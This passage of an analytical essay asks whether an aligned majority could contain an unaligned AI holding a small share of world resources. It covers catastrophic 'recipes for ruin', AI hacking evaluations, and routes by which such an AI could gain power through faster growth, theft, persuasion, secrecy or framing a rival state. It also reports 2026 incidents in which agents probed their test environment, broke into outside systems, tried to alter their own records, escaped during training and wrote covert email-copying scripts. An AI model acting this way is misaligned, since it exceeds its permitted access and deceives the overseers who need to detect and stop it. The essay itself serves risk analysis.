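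Its resources would also make more inventions affordable. At $100,000 a year for each worker, the bomb that takes five people a year to build would cost half a million dollars in labour. An AI with an income of a trillion dollars a year could pay for 20,000 such bombs with 1% of that income. Bostrom notes that moving hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be a formidable task. Money would be of limited help with this, since every extra worker might reveal the plan.

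A small holder therefore adds most to the danger when an invention costs more than a cult can pay but less than about a trillion dollars. If an invention costs less than that range, human members of the residual can use it too, and the world is in danger with or without an unaligned AI. The small holder can't afford an invention that costs more. Nuclear weapons already fall within the range, although they are hard to make in secret.

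### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed procedures that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage worldwide, and that nobody could effectively control. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But a strong enough spark and a little oxygen would ignite the magnesium, which burns so hot that it can take more oxygen from the surrounding carbon dioxide, so the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which anybody could start such a fire.

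The example shows that ordinary chemistry could allow a recipe for ruin on some possible planet, but it is no evidence that Earth has one. Nielsen makes a related point about nuclear weapons. Their high cost has little to do with energy, since a kiloton's worth of electricity costs only about $50,000. The obstacle is fissile material, and he thinks an unknown process that overcomes it is at least conceivable.

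His 2025 talk considers artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen argues that aligning such systems would not remove the danger, which comes from the power they give whoever controls them. A deep understanding of biology or physics can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. If recipes for ruin exist, AI that speeds up science will help people find them sooner. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and some open-source developers will want models that don't refuse. Refusals are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model and made it far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. He adds that alignment research makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up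 dangerous discoveries.

If this is right, a majority with aligned AI is less safe than it sounds. Its own research might find a recipe first, and the unaligned AI could then steal it. Some people in the majority might even use it themselves. But Nielsen's argument depends on recipes that a few people with unrestricted AI could carry out. If even the easiest recipe needed a large industrial project, refusals by most AI systems and suppliers would make it much harder to use.

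Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that institutions will cope, using police, intelligence agencies, screening of orders for genetic material, and superintelligent AI on the defenders' side. He accepts that people have dealt with thousands of inventions through institutions and will continue to in the short term. In a postscript, he imagines a sceptic who says that somebody in 5000 BCE would have expected widespread destruction if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. Law and government improved instead, but Nielsen worries that they may not improve fast enough this time.

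### What would have to be true for defence to win

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as poorly governed as it is. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 nobody could have threatened humanity with extinction. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, but this took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now made world-changing destruction possible for smaller actors with far fewer resources, although the laboratory trial with beginners gives little support for that so far.

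People who expect mature technology to favour defence can cite Buterin's argument that defenders advance too, and models in which growth on both sides helps the attacker only for a while. In Bostrom's account, too, a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, although he thinks this may never happen for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones.

Fire is a cheap means of destruction that people have learned to contain. A match costs almost nothing, while the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, a little under 2% of its economy, according to Nielsen. People changed building materials, wrote fire codes and installed alarms rather than making matches safe. Nielsen suggests that they could protect buildings against pathogens in a similar way if biological disasters became common enough. He cites an observation that high-containment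 biological laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property.

The majority could therefore afford a defence that costs far more than the attack, but such a defence has to be possible. Fire needs fuel, and a disease needs a path from one body to the next. For the optimists to be right, every weapon that spreads by itself must have some similar need that people can afford to block, and they must block it before somebody uses the weapon. Weapons that don't spread by themselves are less of a problem for this view, because the majority can outspend the attacker on finding and stopping them.

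The pessimists are right if there is even one exception that a small holder could discover, afford and prepare in secret. That condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because one barrier can stop many different weapons, as masks and clean air do. Even if the optimists are right about mature technology, billions of people could die before it matures.

### Distance as a defence

Christiano's original question was about the universe's resources in the very long run, so some people have asked how a contest in space would go with an AI that held only a small share of them. In a July 2025 talk on this, "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive competition even if people solved alignment and every AI did what its owner wanted.

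Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from a problem people often confuse with them, in which one side wants the very thing the other hopes to avoid. In an arms race, both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits. His example of the other problem is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would need the galaxy's matter to make them, so it could agree with humans not to race. The locust-like rival would refuse, and humans couldn't match its strategy without burning what they wanted to keep.

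How much a 1% advantage in speed matters depends on physics and engineering. If one side travelled at 50% of the speed of light and the other at 50.5%, the faster side would make up a century's head start in about 10,000 years. If both could travel at almost the speed of light, extra fuel would give the locusts very little extra speed. Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures probably require people to restrict some kinds of competition. He also admitted his example was "a little cheat-sy", because he had chosen the rival's values to make coordination impossible. An actual unaligned AI might have quite different values.

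Carlsmith was surprised how often people told him they were confident that space favours the defender. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thought there was about an 80% chance that it does, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter reasoned that places in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of its resources. On this view, an actor that claimed 1% of the galaxies could keep them but would struggle to take more.

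A serious counterargument from the same commenter is that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to move unpredictably, which would make them easy to hit from far away. A projectile doesn't slow down in empty space, so distance protects a target mainly by giving it time to move or prepare. A weapon that travels ten light years at half the speed of light takes 20 years to arrive, and the defender sees the launch ten years before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about five weeks.

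### Vacuum decay

Some theories in physics allow empty space to drop to a lower energy state. If this hypothetical process, called vacuum decay, began anywhere, it would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even people far away would have almost no warning and nothing to shoot down. Commenters on the talk raised the possibility that somebody with very few resources could use it to destroy everything, unless people were policing against it everywhere.

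Guarding against vacuum decay would be a weakest-link task, because a single failure in any inhabited star system would be enough to start the collapse. The collapse would spare only colonies so far away that the expansion of the universe kept it from ever reaching them.

One reader thought it contradictory to take vacuum decay seriously and still expect space to favour defence. The commenter who had given the 80% figure replied that it concerned attempts to take resources, which vacuum decay gives to nobody. The distinction is fair, but it limits how reassuring the figure can be, because the 80% covers a small holder that wants more territory and not one that would accept having nothing as long as everyone else had nothing too.

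The commenter put the chance that anyone could ever cause vacuum decay at around 40%, citing the best-informed people they had heard from. The commenter gave no calculation, and the figure covers any possible technology, however advanced, so it is not an estimate of the chance that an AI could do this within a century. Bostrom reports analyses that found a completely negligible risk from particle accelerators. He adds that a hidden flaw in such an analysis is far more likely than the extreme bad luck it describes.

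### Evidence about inventions that don't exist

The table lists the mechanisms in this part of the debate roughly from least to most speculative.

| Mechanism | What people know | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Some biologists think immune systems would miss them | How well they would survive and spread in nature |
| Easily made nuclear weapons | The weapons work, and their energy content is cheap | Whether anything could replace scarce fissile material or make it easy to produce |
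| Fast-expanding rivals in space | Physics permits travel between stars | Whether wasteful rivals would be faster, and whether first arrivals could hold what they took |
| Deliberate vacuum decay | Some theories allow the vacuum to decay | Whether it can, and whether anybody could trigger it |

The record of past inventions is weak evidence about future ones. Suppose that people have drawn 1,000 balls from Bostrom's urn without finding a black one, and will draw another 1,000. Someone who initially thought every proportion of black balls was equally likely should now put the probability of drawing at least one black ball at about 50%. Someone who was initially 50% sure that the urn held no black balls, and otherwise thought every proportion equally likely, should put it at about 0.05%. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 because of the starting assumptions. Both also assume that new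 balls resemble the old ones, which may not hold if AI explores kinds of technology that people never reached.

The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a black ball that killed everyone. The bias is smaller for a catastrophe at Bostrom's 15% threshold, which would leave billions of witnesses.

The absence of natural accidents is better evidence against a disaster that needs only common conditions than against one that needs a careful design. Some people argue that if a very simple disaster were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen discusses this argument for ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them, whereas an adversary who understood water well wouldn't search at random.

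Expert analysis can help, but its record is mixed. Physicists in the 1940s correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. If a calculation gives a disaster a one in a billion chance, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters more than the calculated figure.

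A map of dangerous technologies like the one Ćirković proposes might provide better evidence, and the warning about mirror life shows that scientists can sometimes identify a danger before anybody builds it. But the map's makers would face Szilard's problem, because a good map would also help a small holder that stole it. Nielsen admits that scientists are tempted to prove that such recipes exist, but he thinks they should resist. It is probably safer to look for limits that apply to a whole class of weapons, such as the limit on how many particles a person can breathe out.

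None of this evidence supports a confident estimate of the risk, but even a low risk could justify a great deal of spending on prevention. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a small holder could find a recipe that would kill 1.2 billion people before a defence existed, and have the resources to use it. If there were also a 50% chance that it would use the recipe, and a 50% chance that the majority would then fail to stop it, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.25% and the expected death toll would be 15 million.

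The claim that any foothold is dangerous also requires a recipe for catastrophe that is cheap enough for the AI with the smallest foothold. An AI with 1% of world output could afford a recipe that cost $100 billion, but an AI with a thousandth of that share would have only about $1 billion a year. More footholds also wouldn't multiply the risk in the usual way, because if no recipe exists, even a hundred unaligned AIs will not find one.

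Low and uncertain probabilities also weaken the case for some of the remedies. Carlsmith warns that the control needed to prevent dangerous competition could become totalitarian or end growth and discovery. A remedy that removed a 1.25% chance of the catastrophe above would have a serious drawback if it created a 1% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny. Nielsen hopes that cryptography could allow surveillance that detects dangerous activity without giving whoever runs it much power over everyone else, but he doesn't think anybody knows how to do this yet.

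## Would a small share stay small?

People who think the majority can contain the AI usually treat its 1% share as fixed, but their case would be much weaker if that share rose to 10%. With ten vital targets, the lottery formula gives an attacker with 1% of the resources a 9% chance of winning the one it attacks, and an attacker with 10% a 53% chance. The AI could therefore become far more dangerous long before it matched everyone else combined. It could increase its share by investing faster than others, by stealing, or by persuading those who control more resources.

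*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity currently has all the power, so it can lose that power only by making a mistake it can't reverse. If an unaligned AI holds a small share of the world's resources, people have already made at least one mistake, though perhaps a reversible one.

### Faster growth

The majority starts with 99 times the AI's resources. If both sides grow continuously and the AI's growth rate is higher by *g*, the ratio of the AI's resources to the majority's grows by a factor of e^(*gt*) in *t* years. The AI catches up when that factor reaches 99, after ln(99)/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*.

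| The AI's lead in growth | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 240 | 460 |
| 5 points | 48 | 92 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 |
| 30 points | 8 | 15 |
| Ratio doubles every year | 3.5 | 6.6 |

China's economy grew from under 2% of world output in 1990 to about 18% in 2021, measured at market exchange rates. That equals a lead of 8 to 9 points for three decades, so the middle of the table is not far-fetched. But everyone could see China growing, and other countries had decades to respond. The last row is much harder to believe. Young companies sometimes double their size relative to the economy in a year, but an AI that already had more than a trillion dollars a year would have to find customers, chips and factories worth another trillion in the first year alone.

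Christiano suggested that the AI's share might grow because people spend most of what they have on living, while an AI that cared only about the distant future could put everything into influencing it. If humans devoted a tenth of their resources to this and the AI devoted all of its own, he wouldn't be too surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regarded this as a one-time advantage. One reader called that too glib, because humanity could lose much of the universe's potential value even from a one-time loss.

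If the AI can reinvest what it gains, its advantage recurs every year instead of coming only once. Suppose that all investments return 10% a year, that the AI reinvests everything, and that the majority reinvests a quarter. The AI then grows at 10% a year and the majority at 2.5%, and the AI catches up in 61 years. If advanced AI raised all returns to 40%, the same habits would make the AI grow 30 percentage points faster than the majority, and it would catch up in 15 years. Human spending habits that are harmless in today's economy could be dangerous in a much faster-growing one.

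Christiano thought a majority might take back the advantage, for instance by taxing savers. In the example with 10% returns, a yearly tax of 7.5% on everyone's wealth would stop the AI's share from rising if the majority reinvested the revenue. If it spent the revenue instead, the tax would slow both sides' growth equally, and the AI's share would keep rising at the same rate. With 40% returns, the tax would have to be 30% a year.

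Economists have usually been wary of such taxes. One of Korinek and Lockwood's (2026) principles of good taxation is that governments should avoid taxing the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need before they will invest at all. But they also expect taxes on capital, which now supplement other taxes, to become the main taxes in an economy centred on artificial general intelligence, where taxes on labour and consumption no longer matter. The majority might therefore have roughly the right kind of tax for other reasons. Tax collectors wouldn't need to know which owner was an unaligned AI, but they would need to find its wealth, which it could hold through companies or human partners in countries that did not cooperate.

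An AI can also run more copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat all of humanity. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, until their economy was at least as big as the human one.

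Karnofsky considered the objection that no single actor could win because many companies and governments would have AI. He replied that this balance of power wouldn't help if AI systems collectively had different goals from humans and cooperated against them, because the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. His reply is reasonable if nearly all AI is unaligned. But when the majority owns 99% of the computing power and its AI works for it, it can run 99 copies for every one the small holder runs, so the argument from numbers favours humans.

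*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a hacking test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, or about $11 an hour. At that price, a trillion dollars a year would keep about 10 million copies working around the clock, if enough chips existed. That is a huge workforce, but far smaller than the one Karnofsky estimated. He assumed that running a model is cheap compared with training it, which is less true of the latest models because they do their best work by using a great deal of computing power on each task.

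### Theft

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs could also break into other people's computers. He based this on a general impression that security holes are widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since measured how well models attack simulated company networks without human help. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps per run.

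A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had finished. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder test, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table includes the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

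| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 completed |
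| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run company would be. It had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AI agents also broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

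The pace of improvement in AI hacking suggests that a modest lead in time could be worth a lot to the majority, and that the small holder would gain a lot by stealing a newer model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At the February rate, an attacker whose models were a year behind the majority's could manage only tasks about a sixth as long. The February estimate is shaky, because it covers few models and AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

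An unaligned AI would probably gain less from stealing money than from copying AI models or chip designs. The largest known theft of cryptocurrency took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. An AI with 1% of world output would need about 800 such thefts a year to double its income, and owners notice when their money disappears. They may not notice when a model or design is copied, because they still have the original. Such copying could make the AI much more effective without changing its measured share of the world's resources, so a majority that watched only wealth might miss it.

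Defenders use the same models as attackers. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests.

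This is weaker evidence than the attack results. AISI counted successful attacks under known conditions. Defenders' reports of finding more flaws do not show how many they fixed, and Anthropic's spending is a measure of effort rather than results. Repair matters because many systems stay unpatched for years. Haigh now advises organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which would be a drastic change for a water company running old equipment.

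*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a matter of spending. AISI found that models got further when they used more tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work. If this continues, defenders will have to use more tokens finding a system's holes than attackers will use exploiting them.

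On this account, a 99 to 1 advantage should be decisive for software that everyone shares, since one search protects every user. It helps much less with how each organisation sets up its own network. If the majority divided its 99 units equally among a million organisations, the small holder would have about 10,000 times the resources of any one of them. The majority could do better by sharing its AI defenders as well as its software, but those defenders would need access to a million private networks.

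### Lohn's arguments for each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from earlier writers that computer networks favour defence and nine that they favour attack. The arguments in each row below are not paired.

| For defence | For attack |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defence can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
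| Defenders can observe their networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can provide local resources | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through all the defences | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defence requires reliability |
| Attack takes time | Defence has more bureaucracy |
| Attack risks escalation | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities |
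| Attackers are illegitimate | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities |

Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field, because AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He called his assessments preliminary and uncertain. He also noted that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by six orders of magnitude, so comparing the two sides' budgets is not enough to tell which would win.

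Some of the arguments change when the attacker is an AI with 1% of the world's resources. Defenders would outnumber attackers almost by definition, although the AI could run millions of copies. The argument that attacks take time is somewhat weaker if a model can do in a few hours what would take skilled people days. The argument about the risk of escalation is stronger, because people would likely try to shut down an unaligned AI they caught hacking, whereas a state would likely face protests and sanctions. That should make the AI cautious about large thefts while it remains small. Bureaucracy may be the majority's most stubborn disadvantage, since faster AI will not by itself speed up the majority's committees.

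### Persuasion

The AI could also gain the use of resources by winning over whoever controls them. If it started with 1% of the world's resources and won over whoever controlled another 10%, it would have the use of 11%. Reaching that share through growth alone would take about 25 years if its resources grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's.

Researchers have found that conversations with AI can change people's opinions. Getting people to donate real money would be a better test of persuasion, because someone who only has to state an opinion loses nothing by agreeing.

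A minister who let an AI run part of an army would be giving up far more than someone who makes a donation, and would normally have colleagues, lawyers and an aligned AI to consult first. The AI could approach many such people, but any of them might report it. If each of 1,000 officials had a 0.1% chance of agreeing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. If each also had a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 0.004%. Secret persuasion on this scale works only if the people approached do not realise there is anything to report, for example because they believe they are dealing with an ordinary company.

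Christiano thought persuasion could make the strategy-stealing assumption fail in two ways. First, if an aligned AI tries to do whatever its user wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what the user wants. People could protect themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but he thought they might refuse, because cutting themselves off from others is a greater sacrifice than avoiding physical dangers. Second, it may be easier to persuade people of some goals than of others, in which case those with less persuasive goals cannot use persuasion as effectively as their rivals. In the comments, he added a simpler worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

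### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that small forces have sometimes conquered large parts of the world with only slightly better technology and more cunning. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million people in two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

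Cortés conquered the Aztecs with an army made up mostly of local allies. By Kokotajlo's account, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of their own army. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight, and the Spanish later broke the treaties they had made with them. Kokotajlo argued that AI could gain power in a similar way, and suggested imagining a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers ended up in charge.

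According to Macmillan's textbook account, *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, historians similarly attribute the conquests to the conquerors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires. Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war and formed alliances with local peoples on his way to the capital. If alliances explain so much, these conquests are good evidence that 1% can recruit part of a divided 99%, but weak evidence that it can defeat a united one.

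How much disease contributed is more disputed. Another textbook account, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, says smallpox helped Cortés take Tenochtitlán as much as military resources and strategy did. Some of Kokotajlo's readers went further and argued that epidemics destroyed the societies that might have resisted. One thought a population that had lost 90% of its people no longer had a working civilisation, so comparing the sizes of the two sides was misleading.

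Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed his allies too, and that he still had to defeat an enormous army. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. After reading three histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo kept his original conclusion. His reply about timing is a good one for Mexico, but Peru was already suffering from a devastating plague when Pizarro came. Afonso's conquest, the one without disease, was also the least impressive, since he took ports but did not conquer the great empires of Asia.

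A reader offered a better example of conquest without an epidemic. In 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey after persuading the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The company had started with a trading post and went on to gain the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, a rich country, mostly because it had picked the right man to approach.

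None of these conquerors faced opponents with equally good advisers. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans, whereas Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Japan was also far behind in weapons when the Western powers forced their way in during the 1850s, but it modernised and kept its independence. One explanation in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay is that the Japanese were not at a disadvantage in diplomacy and strategy. A majority with capable aligned AI should be at least as well placed, if its governments share what they learn. If they treat the unaligned AI as a useful partner in their quarrels with each other, its position will be closer to that of Cortés.

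## Could an aligned majority find and stop the small holder in time?

Christiano's reply to people who fear an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources is that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. If the AI is preparing a pandemic, the other 99 groups have no use for a pandemic of their own, but together they could seize the laboratory. To do so, they would have to:

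- notice that the AI exists and that its goals are dangerous
- work out that a particular theft or attack was its doing
- agree on a response
- have the legal authority to carry it out
- finish before the AI has done serious harm

If the majority had a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps after completing the previous ones, it would have a 59% chance of completing them all.

An AI with 1% of world output would struggle to keep its existence secret, since no company today takes in that much money in a year. It could divide its business among thousands of ordinary-looking firms, but each additional firm would bring more accountants, suppliers and banks that might notice something odd. The commenter who thought 0.25% of the world's resources was enough relied on secrecy, but a false reputation for being aligned could work just as well, even if people knew exactly what the AI owned.

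### How quickly people noticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to July 11–13 and OpenAI's first suspicions to July 19. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20, according to its August 2026 technical report. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, so it knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

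OpenAI had an earlier warning, according to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who sued the company on November 16. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports his allegation that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, because agents were searching for weaknesses in their test environment. OpenAI thought this was part of the test and carried on. After an outage on July 4, it repaired its systems and restarted three days later, and by July 9 the agents were back on the internet. The mistake is understandable because OpenAI had asked the agents to look for weaknesses, but a bank that saw the same behaviour on its network would have had less reason to ignore it.

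Another case took much longer to come out. On June 18, an OpenAI agent reached non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* also mentions the incident. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. The prime minister then announced a forensic investigation to find out whether agents had reached other government systems.

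Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum until Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026). The company had known for weeks, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). It then began to publish incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six reported in September in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), it published four more in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four critical, but had not discovered or disclosed those two until months later.

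Bonta alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had made only 27 of them public. No court has yet tested these figures, and OpenAI rejects the suit's account. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, its spokesman said that the company had added safeguards and published technical reports, and that the whole industry faces such risks.

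The harm from these delays depends on the weapon. If infections doubled every three days, as in *The Four Pillars*, they would grow fivefold in the week between the end of the Hugging Face intrusion and the identification of the agents. In the 12 weeks before Australia's government heard about the Medicare data, 30 infections could become 8 billion if nothing slowed the spread. People would notice an epidemic sooner than a copied file because it would make people ill, but preparations to release the disease might attract no more attention than the Medicare intrusion did.

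OpenAI caught one case before it caused any harm. On November 18, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has added new ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response team, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI will let four outside research groups examine its models, training data and monitoring systems, although it can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

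This kind of learning supports Christiano's expectation, from an interview with 80,000 Hours, that each new AI would enter a world that already contained many systems almost as good. He thought it couldn't seize every computer on the internet, because much dumber AI would already have taken the easy ones. On this view, a small holder would face people who had dealt with clumsier versions of it for years, and who would be better defended if they had repaired the systems those versions broke into.

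### Why a small holder might be harder to stop

The agents of 2026 were not seeking a catastrophe. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve a test. The agents took about 17,600 actions against one company, by Bonta's count. They tried to alter the records of what they had done, but an AI that expected people to destroy it if they found it would probably have been quieter from the start. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist quoted by Denar.mk, thinks models could become much better at concealment within six to 12 months.

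OpenAI also still controlled the hardware. Bonta alleges that some agents gained administrator rights over critical parts of the company's internal systems, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that the agents had taken over a large part of its computing infrastructure. Staff could still repair, restart and pause the machines. To switch off a small holder that owned its own data centres, the majority would have to enter the buildings or cut the power, and the AI could have copies elsewhere.

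The incidents are therefore better evidence of how people respond than of what a small holder could do. They show that a rich, technically expert company can misread a warning, and that a victim may not learn of an intrusion for three months. The true average delay may be longer, because intrusions that are still undetected can't be counted.

Commercial pressure can also cut a response short. After an agent escaped during training on September 20, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. Bonta alleges that the pause lasted only five days. If a company finds it hard to stop profitable work for a week, a government may have trouble ordering a much longer stop on weaker evidence.

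### Identifying the attacker

A government that notices an attack may not know who is behind it. In 2025 RAND asked 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, to play the president's security advisers in four runs of an imaginary crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was responsible.

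Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. An unaligned AI would therefore gain a great deal by making its attack look like a rival state's, since the two governments best able to stop it might prepare to fight each other instead.

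A week later in the scenario, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They rated the government's ability to shut down vulnerable machines as poor, partly because private companies own most of them and foreign firms build some. Two groups discussed off switches for many kinds of products and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

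RAND's scenario gave the AI a large head start, which accounts for some of this pessimism. The advisers also found a few steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These steps save time because they can begin before the investigation ends.

### Legal authority

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), an essay written partly with AI for the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that even a majority that knew which AI was responsible would have to obey its own laws. An unaligned AI can break into servers, steal money and manipulate people, while an aligned one has to ask permission because it acts for people or companies that courts can punish. The table lists the five kinds of organisation the essay says a defensive AI could belong to.

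| Defender | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few rights outside them |
| Police | Stop anyone who breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and has no powers abroad |
| Army | Fight abroad | Can't usually act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Operate secretly, at home or abroad | Discovery may cause a conflict |
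| AI that runs a state | Anything the constitution allows | Needs political control or a democratic mandate |

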